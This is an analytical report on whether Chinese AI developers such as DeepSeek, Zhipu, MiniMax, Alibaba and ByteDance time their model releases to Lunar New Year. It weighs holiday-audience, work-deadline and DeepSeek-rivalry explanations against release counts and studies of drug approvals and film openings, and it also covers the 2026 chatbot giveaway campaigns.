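DeepSeek's best-documented influence is on how Chinese companies release models, and how often. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing AI models. Its *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reported that Baidu had put no models on the site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases there eight- or ninefold. Companies that release more all year will also release more before Lunar New Year, even if they don't time their releases to the holiday.

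### Whether DeepSeek chose the date

DeepSeek has given no sign that it timed R1's release for the holiday. Its English announcement covered the model's performance, licence and prices. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* translated the longer Chinese press release in full. In that release, DeepSeek explained why it had changed its licence, but not why it was releasing R1 that day.

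Some American observers thought the date was political. R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, while the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, said in its publication *The Evening* that the timing was "political in nature", because China wanted to show that the restrictions were futile. An analyst Lim quoted called it a "psyops", and others linked the wave of Chinese releases to Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure.

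Stargate can't explain the timing of R1's release, since Trump presented the plan a day later. The inauguration could, but the only evidence for it, as for the holiday, is that the dates match. IGCC thought DeepSeek had no strong links to the government before it became famous. Deepika Giri of the research firm IDC, another of Lim's analysts, said it was hard to say whether the companies had timed their releases for Chinese New Year. That still seems right, and DeepSeek may have released R1 simply because it was ready that weekend.

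### The holiday DeepSeek missed

If DeepSeek had learned that Lunar New Year was the time to launch, it would presumably have tried to do so again in 2026, but it did not. ChinaTalk had seen nothing official from the company by 18 February, the day after Lunar New Year's Day. In the week before the holiday, DeepSeek did enlarge its chatbot's context window, the amount of text the system can handle at once, from 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a million, or from a long book to several. Users worked out for themselves that they might be testing V4, whereas a company seeking attention would probably have told them.

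The expected release date then kept moving. In early March, TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that V4 was days away. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China's AI ambitions against US rivals*, covering the same report, said V4 would arrive before the annual parliamentary meetings that began on 4 March. In April, Chinese media reported that Liang had told staff to expect a release that month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026). DeepSeek did release a preview of V4 on 24 April, 66 days after Lunar New Year's Day.

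DeepSeek (2026) did not explain the wait in its announcement, though it asked people to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company. The usual explanation is that DeepSeek needed time to adapt V4 to run on Huawei's chips, having trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) reported that, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state television, DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for the switch. State television has an interest in presenting a delay as a step towards national self-reliance, but Huawei confirmed that the whole V4 series ran on its machines and that its chips were used for part of the smaller version's training. DeepSeek was also short of computing power, which Baptista reported was limiting access to the larger version.

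The delay may have a simpler explanation. In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, Raschka considered a gap of about a year between major models reasonable given the work involved, and also mentioned the change of chips. All these explanations concern when DeepSeek could finish V4, and none involves waiting for a better week to release it.

DeepSeek then missed a release date it had announced itself. At the end of June it promised a full release of V4 in mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). The smaller version came out on 31 July and the larger on 13 August.

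### Whether DeepSeek releases before holidays in general

R1 was not the only model that DeepSeek released shortly before a Chinese public holiday. The change log lists new or updated models on 20 dates between May 2024 and October 2026. Six of those dates fell in the ten days before a public holiday.

| Model | Release date | Next holiday | Days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | International New Year, 1 January | 6 |
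| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Lunar New Year, 29 January | 9 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Dragon Boat Festival, 31 May | 3 |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | National Day, 1 October | 9 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | National Day, 1 October | 2 |
| V4 preview | 24 April 2026 | Labour Day, 1 May | 7 |

China has seven public holidays a year, and the ten days before each add up to about a sixth of the calendar. We would therefore expect three or four of the 20 releases to fall in those periods by chance. Six actually did, but six or more would fall there by chance roughly one time in nine.

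Counting only the most famous models makes the pattern look stronger, because V3, R1 and the V4 preview are all in the table. But the other 14 releases include V3.1 in August 2025, V3.2 in December 2025, both full versions of V4, and V4.1-Flash in September 2026, 15 days before the Mid-Autumn Festival. The log also covers only two Lunar New Years, and DeepSeek released a model before only one of them.

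If DeepSeek does have a habit of releasing models just before holidays, it probably wants to finish the work before the team leaves, rather than to reach a larger audience. It released an update to its reasoning model three days before the Dragon Boat Festival, a long weekend with no Gala or red envelopes, and few people would choose that holiday to attract national attention.

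## The case that the holiday is an ordinary deadline

People in most jobs try to finish work before a long holiday. If AI developers do the same, the weeks before Lunar New Year would be busy even if nobody in China used their phones during the break and DeepSeek had never existed. ChinaTalk gave this reason alongside its argument about attention, and Lim had raised it as a possibility a year earlier. The best evidence for it comes from new drug approvals.

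### Clearing desks

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined when regulators in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea approve medicines. Approvals peak in December and in the last ten days of each month. They also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the three Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. The agencies had no calendar-year quotas, and the timing of American companies' applications could not explain the December surge. Cohen and colleagues concluded that officials were finishing pending work before the month or year ended or a holiday began.

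Attention can't easily explain this pre-holiday rush, because drug approvals don't need an audience of families at home. But the Lunar New Year result is among the weakest in the paper. It amounts to about one extra approval per country every three years and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The test also includes Japan, which probably dilutes any effect because Japan has celebrated New Year on 1 January since the nineteenth century. Cohen told the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology that the spike appears in China, but the published test does not separate China from the other two countries.

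Cohen and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a holiday would speed up decisions. A regulator can approve a drug now or pay a cost to wait and learn whether it is safe. Approving now is the better choice when

p > 1 − d / (C − R)

where p is the chance that the drug is safe, d is the cost of waiting, R is the benefit of approving a drug and C is the penalty if it turns out to be unsafe. If C − R is 10 and waiting costs 1, the regulator approves at once only when it is at least 90 percent sure. If an approaching holiday raises the cost of waiting to 2, then 80 percent is enough. More drugs get through, and some of them are worse.

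An AI company with a nearly finished model faces a similar choice. A team that missed the last working day before the 2026 break, Saturday 14 February, would not have been back until Tuesday the 24th. Zhipu replaced GLM-4.7 after 52 days, so a ten-day wait would have used up about a fifth of its time as the company's newest model. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), a Recode China AI newsletter article about the pre-holiday releases, gives such models a shelf life of "months at best".

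If companies do hurry, their pre-holiday models should have more faults. Drugs approved in December had more reported side effects than other drugs, but Cohen and colleagues had no side-effect data from Asia, so they couldn't check whether the same was true of drugs approved there before Lunar New Year. Some of the 2026 AI models had problems. ByteDance suspended some of Seedance 2.0's voice features after a blogger showed that the model could imitate his voice from a photograph of his face, according to ChinaTalk. Travel Tomorrow reported that GLM-5 users faced delays because Zhipu did not have enough chips. Either problem could be a sign of haste, but new models have problems like these in any month.

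The comparison with drug regulators is imperfect because launching a model creates work over the holiday, while signing an approval does not. A company that runs a model for its customers has to keep the servers up and deal with complaints, which is harder when its engineers are travelling. A team that wanted a quiet holiday might well finish the model beforehand and launch it in March.

Recode China AI's account of Chinese office life also counts against the deadline explanation. Companies usually spend the weeks before Lunar New Year reviewing the past year, letting employees rest and planning quietly, it wrote, and AI companies gave up that routine in 2026 because they feared DeepSeek's V4. The account may be true of Chinese companies in general, but it fits AI companies less well, because they were already releasing models in January 2025, before anyone had reason to fear DeepSeek.

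Bonuses might strengthen the deadline. Chinese employers customarily pay a year-end bonus around Lunar New Year, and a manager might want to have a launch to show before then. Cohen and colleagues cite research by Paul Oyer and Ian Larkin on similar surges in sales; Larkin studied people selling business software. But salespeople have quotas with dates attached, and we can only guess whether Chinese AI teams have anything similar. Even if they do, a target for the calendar year would produce a rush in December, when Zhipu released GLM-4.7.

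### Investors and developers

Zhipu and MiniMax had another reason to hurry, because they had new shareholders to satisfy after listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion, which Travel Tomorrow said would go into developing GLM-5, so its investors were waiting for that model.

Zhipu and MiniMax both benefited. Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026) reported on Friday 13 February that Zhipu's shares had more than doubled that week and MiniMax's had risen by about 40 percent, while an index of Hong Kong technology companies barely moved. MiniMax gained another 25 percent the following Monday, in a shortened session before the exchange closed for the holiday. Both companies' shares had by then at least quadrupled since January, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026).

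The new models don't account for all of the rise in Zhipu's share price. Zhipu had also raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 percent and hired advisers for a second listing in Shanghai. Few of its shares were being traded, which exaggerates price movements, and some investors were betting on a release from DeepSeek. The rise also shows only how investors reacted, not why Zhipu's managers picked the date.

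The listings explain why these two companies wanted to release something soon, but they don't explain the timing before New Year as well. Shareholders would presumably have been just as pleased with a release on 26 February. MiniMax also released models in January 2025, when it had no public shareholders, and ByteDance still has none. Bloomberg also called the pre-holiday period "a crucial window for user adoption". If investors believe that, a company that releases early to please them is still relying indirectly on the holiday audience.

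The customers fit the deadline explanation better. ChinaTalk listed Zhipu's top coding plan at $960 for the first year and Kimi's highest tier at $1,908 a year, and people don't buy such subscriptions on impulse during the holiday. MiniMax advertised that M2.5 cost a dollar an hour to run. ByteDance included a model for programmers in Doubao-Seed-2.0 and promoted it together with its own coding software. The Information discussed ByteDance's and Alibaba's plans for new models in the context of their rivalry in cloud computing, where the customers are businesses.

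Many of these customers are outside China. Recode China AI observed that the companies now announce models in fluent English and compare them with American ones, and that Moonshot's overseas revenue from developers had quadrupled since November 2025. A programmer in Berlin works as usual on Lunar New Year's Eve and has no special reason to notice a Chinese model that week. The holiday affects her only because Moonshot's staff may be away when she emails them.

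None of this applies to the video generators or to models that also run a popular chatbot. Alibaba, for example, sells Qwen3.5 to developers, but it was also paying to bring families to the Qwen app.

### Why film studios open on the same weekends

Companies that release products at the same time have to share the public's attention. Economists have studied this problem most closely in American cinema, where tickets cost about the same all year and studios compete partly by choosing when to open their films.

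Studios save their biggest films for holiday weekends, which bring in the most money. A full cinema on the Fourth of July could therefore mean that people like going to the cinema in July, or only that the good films are showing then.

Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, found a way to separate the two. He used the weekly takings of 1,956 widely released films from 1985 to 1999, following each for up to ten weeks, and treated a film's draw in a given week as the sum of three parts:

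draw = θ + τ − λ × (weeks since release)

θ is the film's own appeal, which stays the same throughout its run, τ is how much people want to see films in that week of the year, and λ is the rate at which audiences tire of the film. Films run for weeks, so the same film plays in both good and bad weeks. If every film playing in a given week does better than expected, the cause must be the week. Summer and winter films never play at the same time, but they can be compared through spring films, which overlap with both.

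About half of the seasonal variation in sales came from the films themselves. Demand also peaked later than the industry believed. Studios competed to release films around Memorial Day at the end of May, although demand was not high until July, and they avoided Labor Day in early September, when demand was surprisingly strong. Weeks with higher demand tended to have weaker competition, whereas sensible scheduling would have crowded the best weeks enough to cancel out their advantage. Einav estimated that rearranging the releases could have raised the industry's revenue by at most 14 percent, with part of that gain coming from collusion between the studios.

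He then modelled how the three most appealing films of each season chose among the five weeks around a holiday. Their choices fitted the pattern of total sales much better than the pattern of underlying demand. The studios had apparently credited the holiday with crowds that their own films had drawn. Such a mistake can last for decades because no studio tests it by opening a blockbuster on Labor Day. It is also safer for an executive to fail on a traditional weekend than on an unusual one. But some of the same crowding could occur without any mistake if studios choose dates before they know how good the competing films are.

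The published version, *Seasonality in the U.S. motion picture industry* (Einav 2007), is more cautious. It still finds that demand varies much less than sales, but it describes the two patterns as only "slightly different" and reports that the biggest films open when demand is highest. *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (Einav 2010) concludes that releases cluster too much around big holiday weekends and that moving some of them by a week or two would increase revenue.

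The belief that Lunar New Year is a good time to launch could survive in the same way. Reporters write a lot about Chinese AI in the weeks when Chinese companies release many models, and a manager who reads the coverage may conclude that the season caused it. To test this, a researcher would need weekly usage figures for many models over several years, to follow each model through busy and quiet weeks as Einav did with films.

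A launch date probably matters less for an AI model than for a film, because the average film earns almost 40 percent of its box office in its first week, while a good model can keep attracting customers for months. Studios also announce release dates about five months ahead, and they moved more than 60 percent of the films in Einav's data at least once, often to avoid a rival. AI companies seldom announce a date, so their rivals have to rely on leaks. Some of the collisions in February 2026 may have been accidents that a published schedule would have prevented.

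### Six releases in one week: an invented example

Suppose that people have 100 units of attention for AI in a normal week, and that a single major release gets all 100. In the week before Lunar New Year they have 300, but six companies release models and share the attention equally. Each company gets 50, half of what it would have got by releasing alone in a normal week.

If the companies cared only about attention and quiet weeks were available, they would leave the holiday week until only three remained, with 100 units each. A larger audience can therefore justify a larger cluster, but only in proportion to the audience's size. Six companies would be content with the holiday week only if it offered 600 units, six times the normal amount. If it offers 300, something besides the larger audience must explain why six choose it.

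The best release may take most of the attention. Suppose it gets 200 and the other five get 20 each. A company with a one-in-six chance of being the best can still expect only 50. It should join only if it puts its chances above 44 percent, and at most two of the six can be right about that. Such a contest should therefore attract the companies with the strongest models and deter the rest, unless several of them overrate themselves. Belleflamme and Paolini (2015) reached a similar result for two film studios, where either both open at the peak or only the one that has spent more does. In data on more than 1,500 American films in ten countries, films with bigger budgets tended to open closer to the peak. Alibaba's New Year's Eve release fits this pattern. MiniMax's M2.5 fits it less well, since Recode China AI considered it a fairly small upgrade.

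A company might also join the holiday releases to avoid losing users it already has. If it loses 60 units' worth of users by sitting out the week, a later solo release that brings in 100 leaves it with a net gain of 40, less than the 50 it would get by releasing with the crowd. All the companies would do better if they spread out their releases, but the first to move away from the holiday would do worse. In that case, the companies with the most users should be the keenest to release something, even a minor update, and they should watch their rivals' release dates more closely than the calendar. Recode China AI suspected that MiniMax had timed M2.5 in response to other companies' models, perhaps including V4.

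The third possibility is that companies release before the holiday because their staff are about to leave, and the 50 units play no part in the decision. Large and small companies would then release in the same few days, whatever they sell and however good it is. Most releases would fall on the last working days, and hardly any during the break. A team that finished in January would release in January. The three large language models released on 12 and 13 February fit this explanation well, as does Moonshot's K2.5 in late January. The two released on New Year's Eve fit only if their teams missed a deadline.

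### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations of company timing make different predictions, though they overlap in places.

| What to look for | Ordinary deadline | Holiday audience | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The days before the October holiday | Also busy | Nothing unusual | Busy only if DeepSeek is expected to release |
| Products released | Business and consumer alike | Mainly consumer | Whatever competes with DeepSeek |
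| Models finished early | Released at once | Held until the holiday | Held until DeepSeek seems close |
| DeepSeek's expected date moves | No effect | No effect | Rivals' dates move too |
| Problems after launch | More than usual | No more than usual | More, if rivals rushed |

There is a little evidence on the first of these. On 1 October 2025, the first day of the National Day holiday, the software developer Willison (2025) tried two models that Chinese laboratories had released in the previous few days, one of them DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp. Releases just before a holiday are consistent with a deadline, but two models in one autumn are too few to establish a habit.

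DeepSeek's delay offers a way to test whether rivals time their releases to DeepSeek's rather than to the holiday. The Decoder reported before the 2026 holiday that DeepSeek's next major model was behind schedule because it had grown so large. A holiday deadline can't make a model finish training sooner. But if rivals were following DeepSeek, they should have rushed out models again in the weeks before V4 appeared in April.

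The third would be the most revealing, but it is the hardest for an outsider to see. A company that finishes a model on 10 January and holds it for a month gives up a large part of the model's useful life, which it would do only if it expected something in return. If the company instead finishes on the morning of 12 February and releases the model that afternoon, its staff may simply want to start their holiday. The release date is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require internal schedules or an engineer willing to say when the work was done.

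## Whether model releases really bunched before the 2026 holiday

Outsiders have to judge bunching by release dates because they can't see when a company finishes a model. In 2026, six major Chinese models came out in the five days up to Lunar New Year's Eve, after two weeks in which the biggest AI companies had released little. But the pre-holiday window as a whole was only a little busier than the other periods that can be checked in the same way, and the week before the October 2025 holiday was nearly as crowded as the week before Lunar New Year.

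### The releases and their dates

The table below covers new versions of a developer's main language model or main video generator, with different sizes of one model counted as a single release. Dates are when the developer announced each model, in Beijing time.

| Date | Model | Developer | Kind | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Alibaba | Reasoning model | Chatbot users and developers |
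| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Language and image model | Mainly developers and businesses |
| 12 February | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Video generator | General public and video makers |
| 12 February | GLM-5 | Zhipu | Language model | Software engineers |
| 12 February | M2.5 | MiniMax | Language model | Developers and businesses |
| 13 February | Doubao-Seed-2.0 | ByteDance | Language models, one for coding | Chatbot users and developers |
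| 16 February | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Language and image model | Chatbot users and developers |
| 16 February | Ling-2.5-1T | Ant Group | Language model | Probably developers |
| By 18 February | Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | Video generator | General public and video makers |

ChinaTalk gave no date for Kling 3.0, so the counts below exclude it. The last column is partly a matter of judgement. TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.5 with swarm of 100 parallel agents* (2026) described K2.5 as a model for developers, enterprises and researchers, but anyone could try it in the Kimi app. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* names enterprises and developers as the users of M2.5, but includes general conversation among its uses.

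Published dates for these models often differ by a day or more, partly because of time zones. TestingCatalog's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking debuts with focus on hard math, code* (2026) dates Alibaba's English-language post about the model to 26 January, but Deep News' *Alibaba Officially Launches! Qwen's Most Powerful Model Has Arrived* reported that Alibaba Cloud announced it on WeChat on the morning of the 27th. Similarly, NVIDIA and ChinaTalk date the K2.5 files to 26 January, while Caixin's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026) and Moonshot's own post give the 27th.

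Sources give four different dates for GLM-5. Google Cloud's *GLM 5* lists it under 10 February. Reuters, in a list of releases carried by The Standard, said Wednesday the 11th. Zhipu's own model log, *New Released*, gives the 12th, and Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) also reported an official release that day. Product Hunt's *Z.ai* lists it under the 13th.

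MiniMax put M2.5 on its overseas website on 11 February, according to Reuters. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, dated the announcement and the downloadable files to the 12th and the model's licence to the 13th. The Reuters list included another ByteDance release from Friday the 13th but still described the Doubao upgrade as expected, so Doubao-Seed-2.0 may have come out very late that day or even on the 14th.

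The choice of release date affects the final week's count only for Seedance 2.0. Asia Society dated its release to 7 February. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest of AI news from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree, recorded that Doubao's official account announced on 12 February that the model was available in the Doubao app and on Doubao's website. The later date is more relevant to a holiday audience, because that is when Doubao's users could start making videos with the model.

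### Whether the window was unusually busy

Releases before New Year must be compared with those at other times to show that the period was busy, and no public source allows a good comparison. The closest is *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models maintained by the American research group Epoch AI. It records publication dates and each developer's country, according to DataHub, which hosts a copy. However, Epoch AI chooses models partly for their citations or number of users, which take time to build up. DataHub's copy dates from March 2026, but its description says the publication dates end in 2025.

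Counting uploads to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, has the opposite problem of including almost everything. Hugging Face's *Chinese AI Labs Heatmap* shows 213 uploads in a year from Alibaba's Qwen team, or about 16 in an average four weeks. Most of these are probably different sizes and variants of a few models. Hugging Face (2026) estimated that half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so a month with many uploads doesn't necessarily have many important releases.

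Two commercial trackers give monthly totals of model releases. LLM Gateway's *AI models released in 2026* lists models the company sells access to, and LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* counts models from all countries.

| Month in 2026 | Chinese models on LLM Gateway | All models on LM Market Cap |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 10 |
| February | 5 | 20 |
| March | 5 | 21 |
| April | 12 | 36 |
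| May | 2 | 13 |
| June | 9 | 17 |
| July | 6 | 34 |

February doesn't stand out in either column, and April was much busier in both. But calendar months don't match the pre-holiday window, which covered the last 12 days of January and the first 16 of February. LLM Gateway's dates are also unreliable. It lists Seedance 2.0 under April and ByteDance's image generator Seedream 5.0 Lite under January, although Reuters reported Seedream's release on 13 February. It has no entry for Doubao-Seed-2.0 or Ling-2.5-1T.

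Correcting these four cases gives nine Chinese models in February and 11 in April. April's total includes four versions of Qwen3.6 and two each of DeepSeek's V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. If all versions of a model count as one, February has eight and April five, so the busier month depends on how versions are counted. The comparison is also biased against April, because lists from Reuters and ChinaTalk fill gaps in the February count and this report has no similar lists for April.

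Counting companies instead of models avoids some of these problems. The next table shows how many of the eight companies introduced earlier released a major model in each of four periods. The release dates come from Epoch AI, the companies' own logs and press reports. The July figures come from Willison (2025), who listed that month's Chinese open models because there had been so many. All the figures are minimums.

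| Four weeks | Holiday that followed | Companies in the four weeks | Companies in the final week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 January 2025 | Lunar New Year | 4 | 2 |
| 4–31 July 2025 | None | 3 | 2 |
| 3–30 September 2025 | National Day | 3 | 3 |
| 20 January–16 February 2026 | Lunar New Year | 5 | 4 |

Both January 2025 figures include Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, which may have come out a day too late to count. Without it, each would be one lower.

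The only entry for the 2024 holiday is the first version of Alibaba's Qwen Plus, which Epoch AI dates to 6 February, four days before Lunar New Year's Day. One entry is not enough to show a cluster.

Five companies out of eight is slightly more than in the other periods. If each company made one major release per quarter, five or more would release in a given four-week window about 6 percent of the time by chance alone. Some companies release models more often. Zhipu's log lists seven main models from July 2025 to August 2026, an average of 64 days apart. If all eight companies kept up that pace, the chance would be nearly one in four.

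The log also suggests that Zhipu hurried GLM-5 only a little, if at all. GLM-5 came out 52 days after GLM-4.7, the shortest gap in the series, but GLM-5.1 followed 54 days later, with no comparable holiday approaching. MiniMax sped up after Lunar New Year. Its M2.1 came out on 23 December, according to models.dev, an open database of AI models. M2.5 followed 51 days later, and M2.7 came 34 days after that.

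### Whether the last week was unusual

The timing within the window is harder to explain by chance. If the eight dated releases had fallen at random over the four weeks, six or more would have landed in the last seven days about once in 240 times. Counting Seedance 2.0 from 7 February leaves five in the last week, and five or more would land there by chance about once in 37 times.

However, those calculations assume that each release was an independent decision, and several probably weren't. ByteDance released two of the six, and Ant Group, which released Ling-2.5-1T on the same day as Qwen3.5, is an Alibaba affiliate.

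Zhipu and MiniMax also tend to release models within days of each other. Zhipu released GLM-4.7 on 22 December, a day before MiniMax released M2.1. GLM-5 and M2.5 came out on the same day in February, and in March Zhipu released GLM-5-Turbo two days before M2.7 came out. The companies may be watching each other, or both trying to impress the same Hong Kong investors. Either way, their shared date in February is weaker evidence of a holiday effect than it first appears.

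On the strictest count, the six releases in the last week reflect three decisions, and the two in January reflect two more. Three of five decisions would fall in the last week by chance about one time in ten. This count is probably too strict, because Zhipu and MiniMax might each have picked the date for the holiday, but it shows how much the result depends on a few companies.

The most useful comparison is with the National Day holiday in October. Three of the eight companies released models in the week before that holiday in 2025, compared with four in the week before Lunar New Year in 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max on September 24, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on September 29, and Zhipu released GLM-4.6 on September 30, the day before the holiday began.

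This fits an ordinary deadline better than an attempt to reach a holiday audience, but the evidence is still thin. V3.2-Exp was an experimental version, and Alibaba had already introduced a version of Qwen3-Max on 5 September. For 2026, LM Market Cap recorded 59 models in September, more than in any other month on its list, but the list doesn't separate Chinese models from American ones.

### American developers in the same weeks

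Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models in the window, even though neither closes for Lunar New Year. Merits & Tree dated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, to 5 February. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and another Anthropic model followed later in the month, judging by the order of LLM Gateway's list.

American releases often come close together. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5 two days later, though no major holiday was near. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) described a "flurry of model announcements" at the end of 2025, starting with Google's Gemini 3 on 18 November. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

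The August cluster shows that competition alone can produce several major releases in a few days. The autumn cluster is less clear, because American engineers may also have been working to a holiday deadline. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all appeared in the two weeks before Thanksgiving, which fell on 27 November.

The models released from 12 to 16 February 2026 were nevertheless mostly Chinese. LLM Gateway lists no American model between Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. A worldwide surge in AI releases would explain why February was busy, but not why Chinese companies released so much that week.

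The American releases also put Chinese firms that waited at a disadvantage. Zhipu said that GLM-5 came close to Claude Opus 4.5 at real programming tasks, but Anthropic had replaced that model a week earlier. If Zhipu had GLM-5 ready before 5 February and held it back for the holiday, it gave up the chance to compare it with Anthropic's latest model. A company that depends on programmers would need a good reason to do that.

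### What came out in the final week, and for whom

The Reuters list adds five smaller launches in the final week. On Tuesday 10 February, Tencent released a compressed language model that can run on a phone, and the startup Dexmal released a model for controlling robots. On Wednesday, the speech-technology company iFlytek released Spark X2 for schools, hospitals, cars and other uses, and NetEase Youdao launched LobsterAI, an assistant that carries out tasks on office computers. ByteDance released Seedream 5.0 Lite on Friday.

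Together with the six major models, that makes 11 launches.

| Day | Launches |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February | 2 |
| Wednesday 11 February | 2 |
| Thursday 12 February | 3 |
| Friday 13 February | 2 |
| Saturday 14 February, last working day | 0 |
| Sunday 15 February, first day of the break | 0 |
| Monday 16 February, New Year's Eve | 2 |

Nine of the 11 releases came between Tuesday and Friday, when most people were still at work. The other two, from Alibaba and its affiliate, came during the break, on New Year's Eve. Apart from those two, the timing fits an ordinary pre-holiday deadline fairly well. People were probably still talking about Seedance 2.0, one of the nine, during the holiday, since it had already gone viral on Chinese social media.

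The list is less complete for earlier weeks. Reuters was covering the last few days before the holiday, so small launches in late January are more likely to be missing. For example, Zhipu released GLM-OCR, a model that reads text in images, on 3 February. Comparing the final week's 11 launches with any earlier week's total would therefore be misleading, though major models are less likely to be missing.

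Few of the products seem designed for a family holiday. Of the six major models in the final week, only Seedance 2.0 was mainly a consumer product. Three were mainly for developers, and two served both developers and users of the companies' popular chatbots. Among the smaller launches, Seedream 5.0 Lite could make New Year pictures, but a robot-control model would be of little use to families on holiday.

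KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* reports that Moonshot told investors its number of paying users worldwide had quadrupled within days of K2.5's release and that it now earned more abroad than in China. Moonshot had an incentive to impress investors, but its claims suggest that it didn't need a Chinese holiday to find customers. It also had another reason to release something in late January. According to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026), news had emerged a few days earlier that the company planned to raise money at a valuation of $4.8 billion.

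M2.5 shows some signs of haste. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) gave it 42 on an index of general ability, two points more than M2.1, but reported that it gave false answers more often than M2.1 on a test of factual knowledge. GLM-5 scored 50 on the same index. MiniMax might have released M2.5 before it was ready to meet a deadline, or it might have accepted the extra errors in return for considerably better performance on office tasks.

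### What the companies planned and what they said

The advance reports of ByteDance's and Alibaba's plans were fairly specific. The Information expected ByteDance to release a language model, an image generator and a video generator in February. TrendForce, relaying Chinese reports on 30 January, named them as Doubao 2.0, Seedream 5.0 and Seedance 2.0. ByteDance released all three on 12 and 13 February, though Seedream came out only in a Lite version.

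TrendForce also reported that Alibaba planned to release Qwen3.5 "during the Lunar New Year holiday", alongside a large marketing campaign for the Qwen app. Alibaba would be competing with ByteDance for chatbot users during the break. If the report was right, it is less likely that Qwen3.5 came out on New Year's Eve only because its team had missed the last working day. Among the models, the evidence for a release aimed at the holiday audience is strongest for Qwen3.5.

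The unnamed sources behind these reports were wrong about DeepSeek's V4 but right about the other four models, so their account of Alibaba's plans is hard to dismiss as guesswork.

Alibaba does not seem to have saved all its work for New Year. Alibaba Cloud's *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits* (2026) gives a version name containing the date 23 January, and the company released the model four days later. In September 2025 the gap for Qwen3-Max was one day. A version date may not be the day a team finished its work, but these dates do not suggest that Alibaba held back a finished model for weeks. It may have reserved the holiday for Qwen3.5, which it could promote together with its app.

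No developer is known to have publicly given the holiday as its reason for a model's release date. Zhipu's log describes GLM-5's ability to handle long engineering tasks, and Alibaba's post promotes Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning, but neither explains the timing. The link to the holiday came from news reports. Longport, an investment platform, ran a section headed "Domestic Large Models Intensively Released During the Spring Festival", and *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI* (Shah, 2026) placed that model's release "just ahead of the Spring Festival holiday". Both accurately describe when the models came out, but neither gives the developers' reasons for choosing those dates.

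## Whether the 2026 giveaways won users who stayed

The reasons for most of the model releases are uncertain, but the companies clearly aimed their giveaways at the holiday audience and reached it. By one count, Alibaba's Qwen app grew from 72 million monthly users in January 2026 to 322 million in February. The February figure was more than half the number of people in China who were using any generative AI at the end of 2025. By August the app had lost nearly half of its February users, but the 175 million who remained were still more than twice the January total. These users don't open the app often, though, and that largely determines whether the giveaway was worth 3 billion yuan.

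### What people had to do for the money

Baidu and Tencent announced their campaigns on Sunday 25 January, according to Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Alibaba began its campaign 12 days later, and ByteDance concentrated on New Year's Eve.

| App | Announced sum | Dates | What a user did | What a user could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 500 million yuan | From 26 January | Joined a New Year event in the app | Up to 10,000 yuan in cash |
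| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 1 billion yuan | 1–17 February | Entered lucky draws in the app | Cash |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3 billion yuan | From 6 February | Bought things by asking the chatbot | Shopping vouchers and cash rewards |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | No figure | 16 February | Used the app during the Spring Festival Gala | Up to 8,888 yuan, or one of 100,000 gifts |

Alibaba gave each Qwen user a 25-yuan voucher, enough for a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, The Information reported. At that price, 3 billion yuan would pay for 120 million vouchers. So many people took up the offer that some takeout shops couldn't keep up with the orders, according to Michigan Public.

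Like WeChat's original red envelopes, Alibaba's voucher benefited people only if they used the product for its intended purpose, which in this case was shopping by talking to a chatbot. Tencent's cash draws were closer to Baidu's 2019 campaign.

ByteDance already had China's most popular chatbot, so it had less need to spend weeks persuading people to install one. Its gifts included drones, 3D printers, electric cars and humanoid robots.

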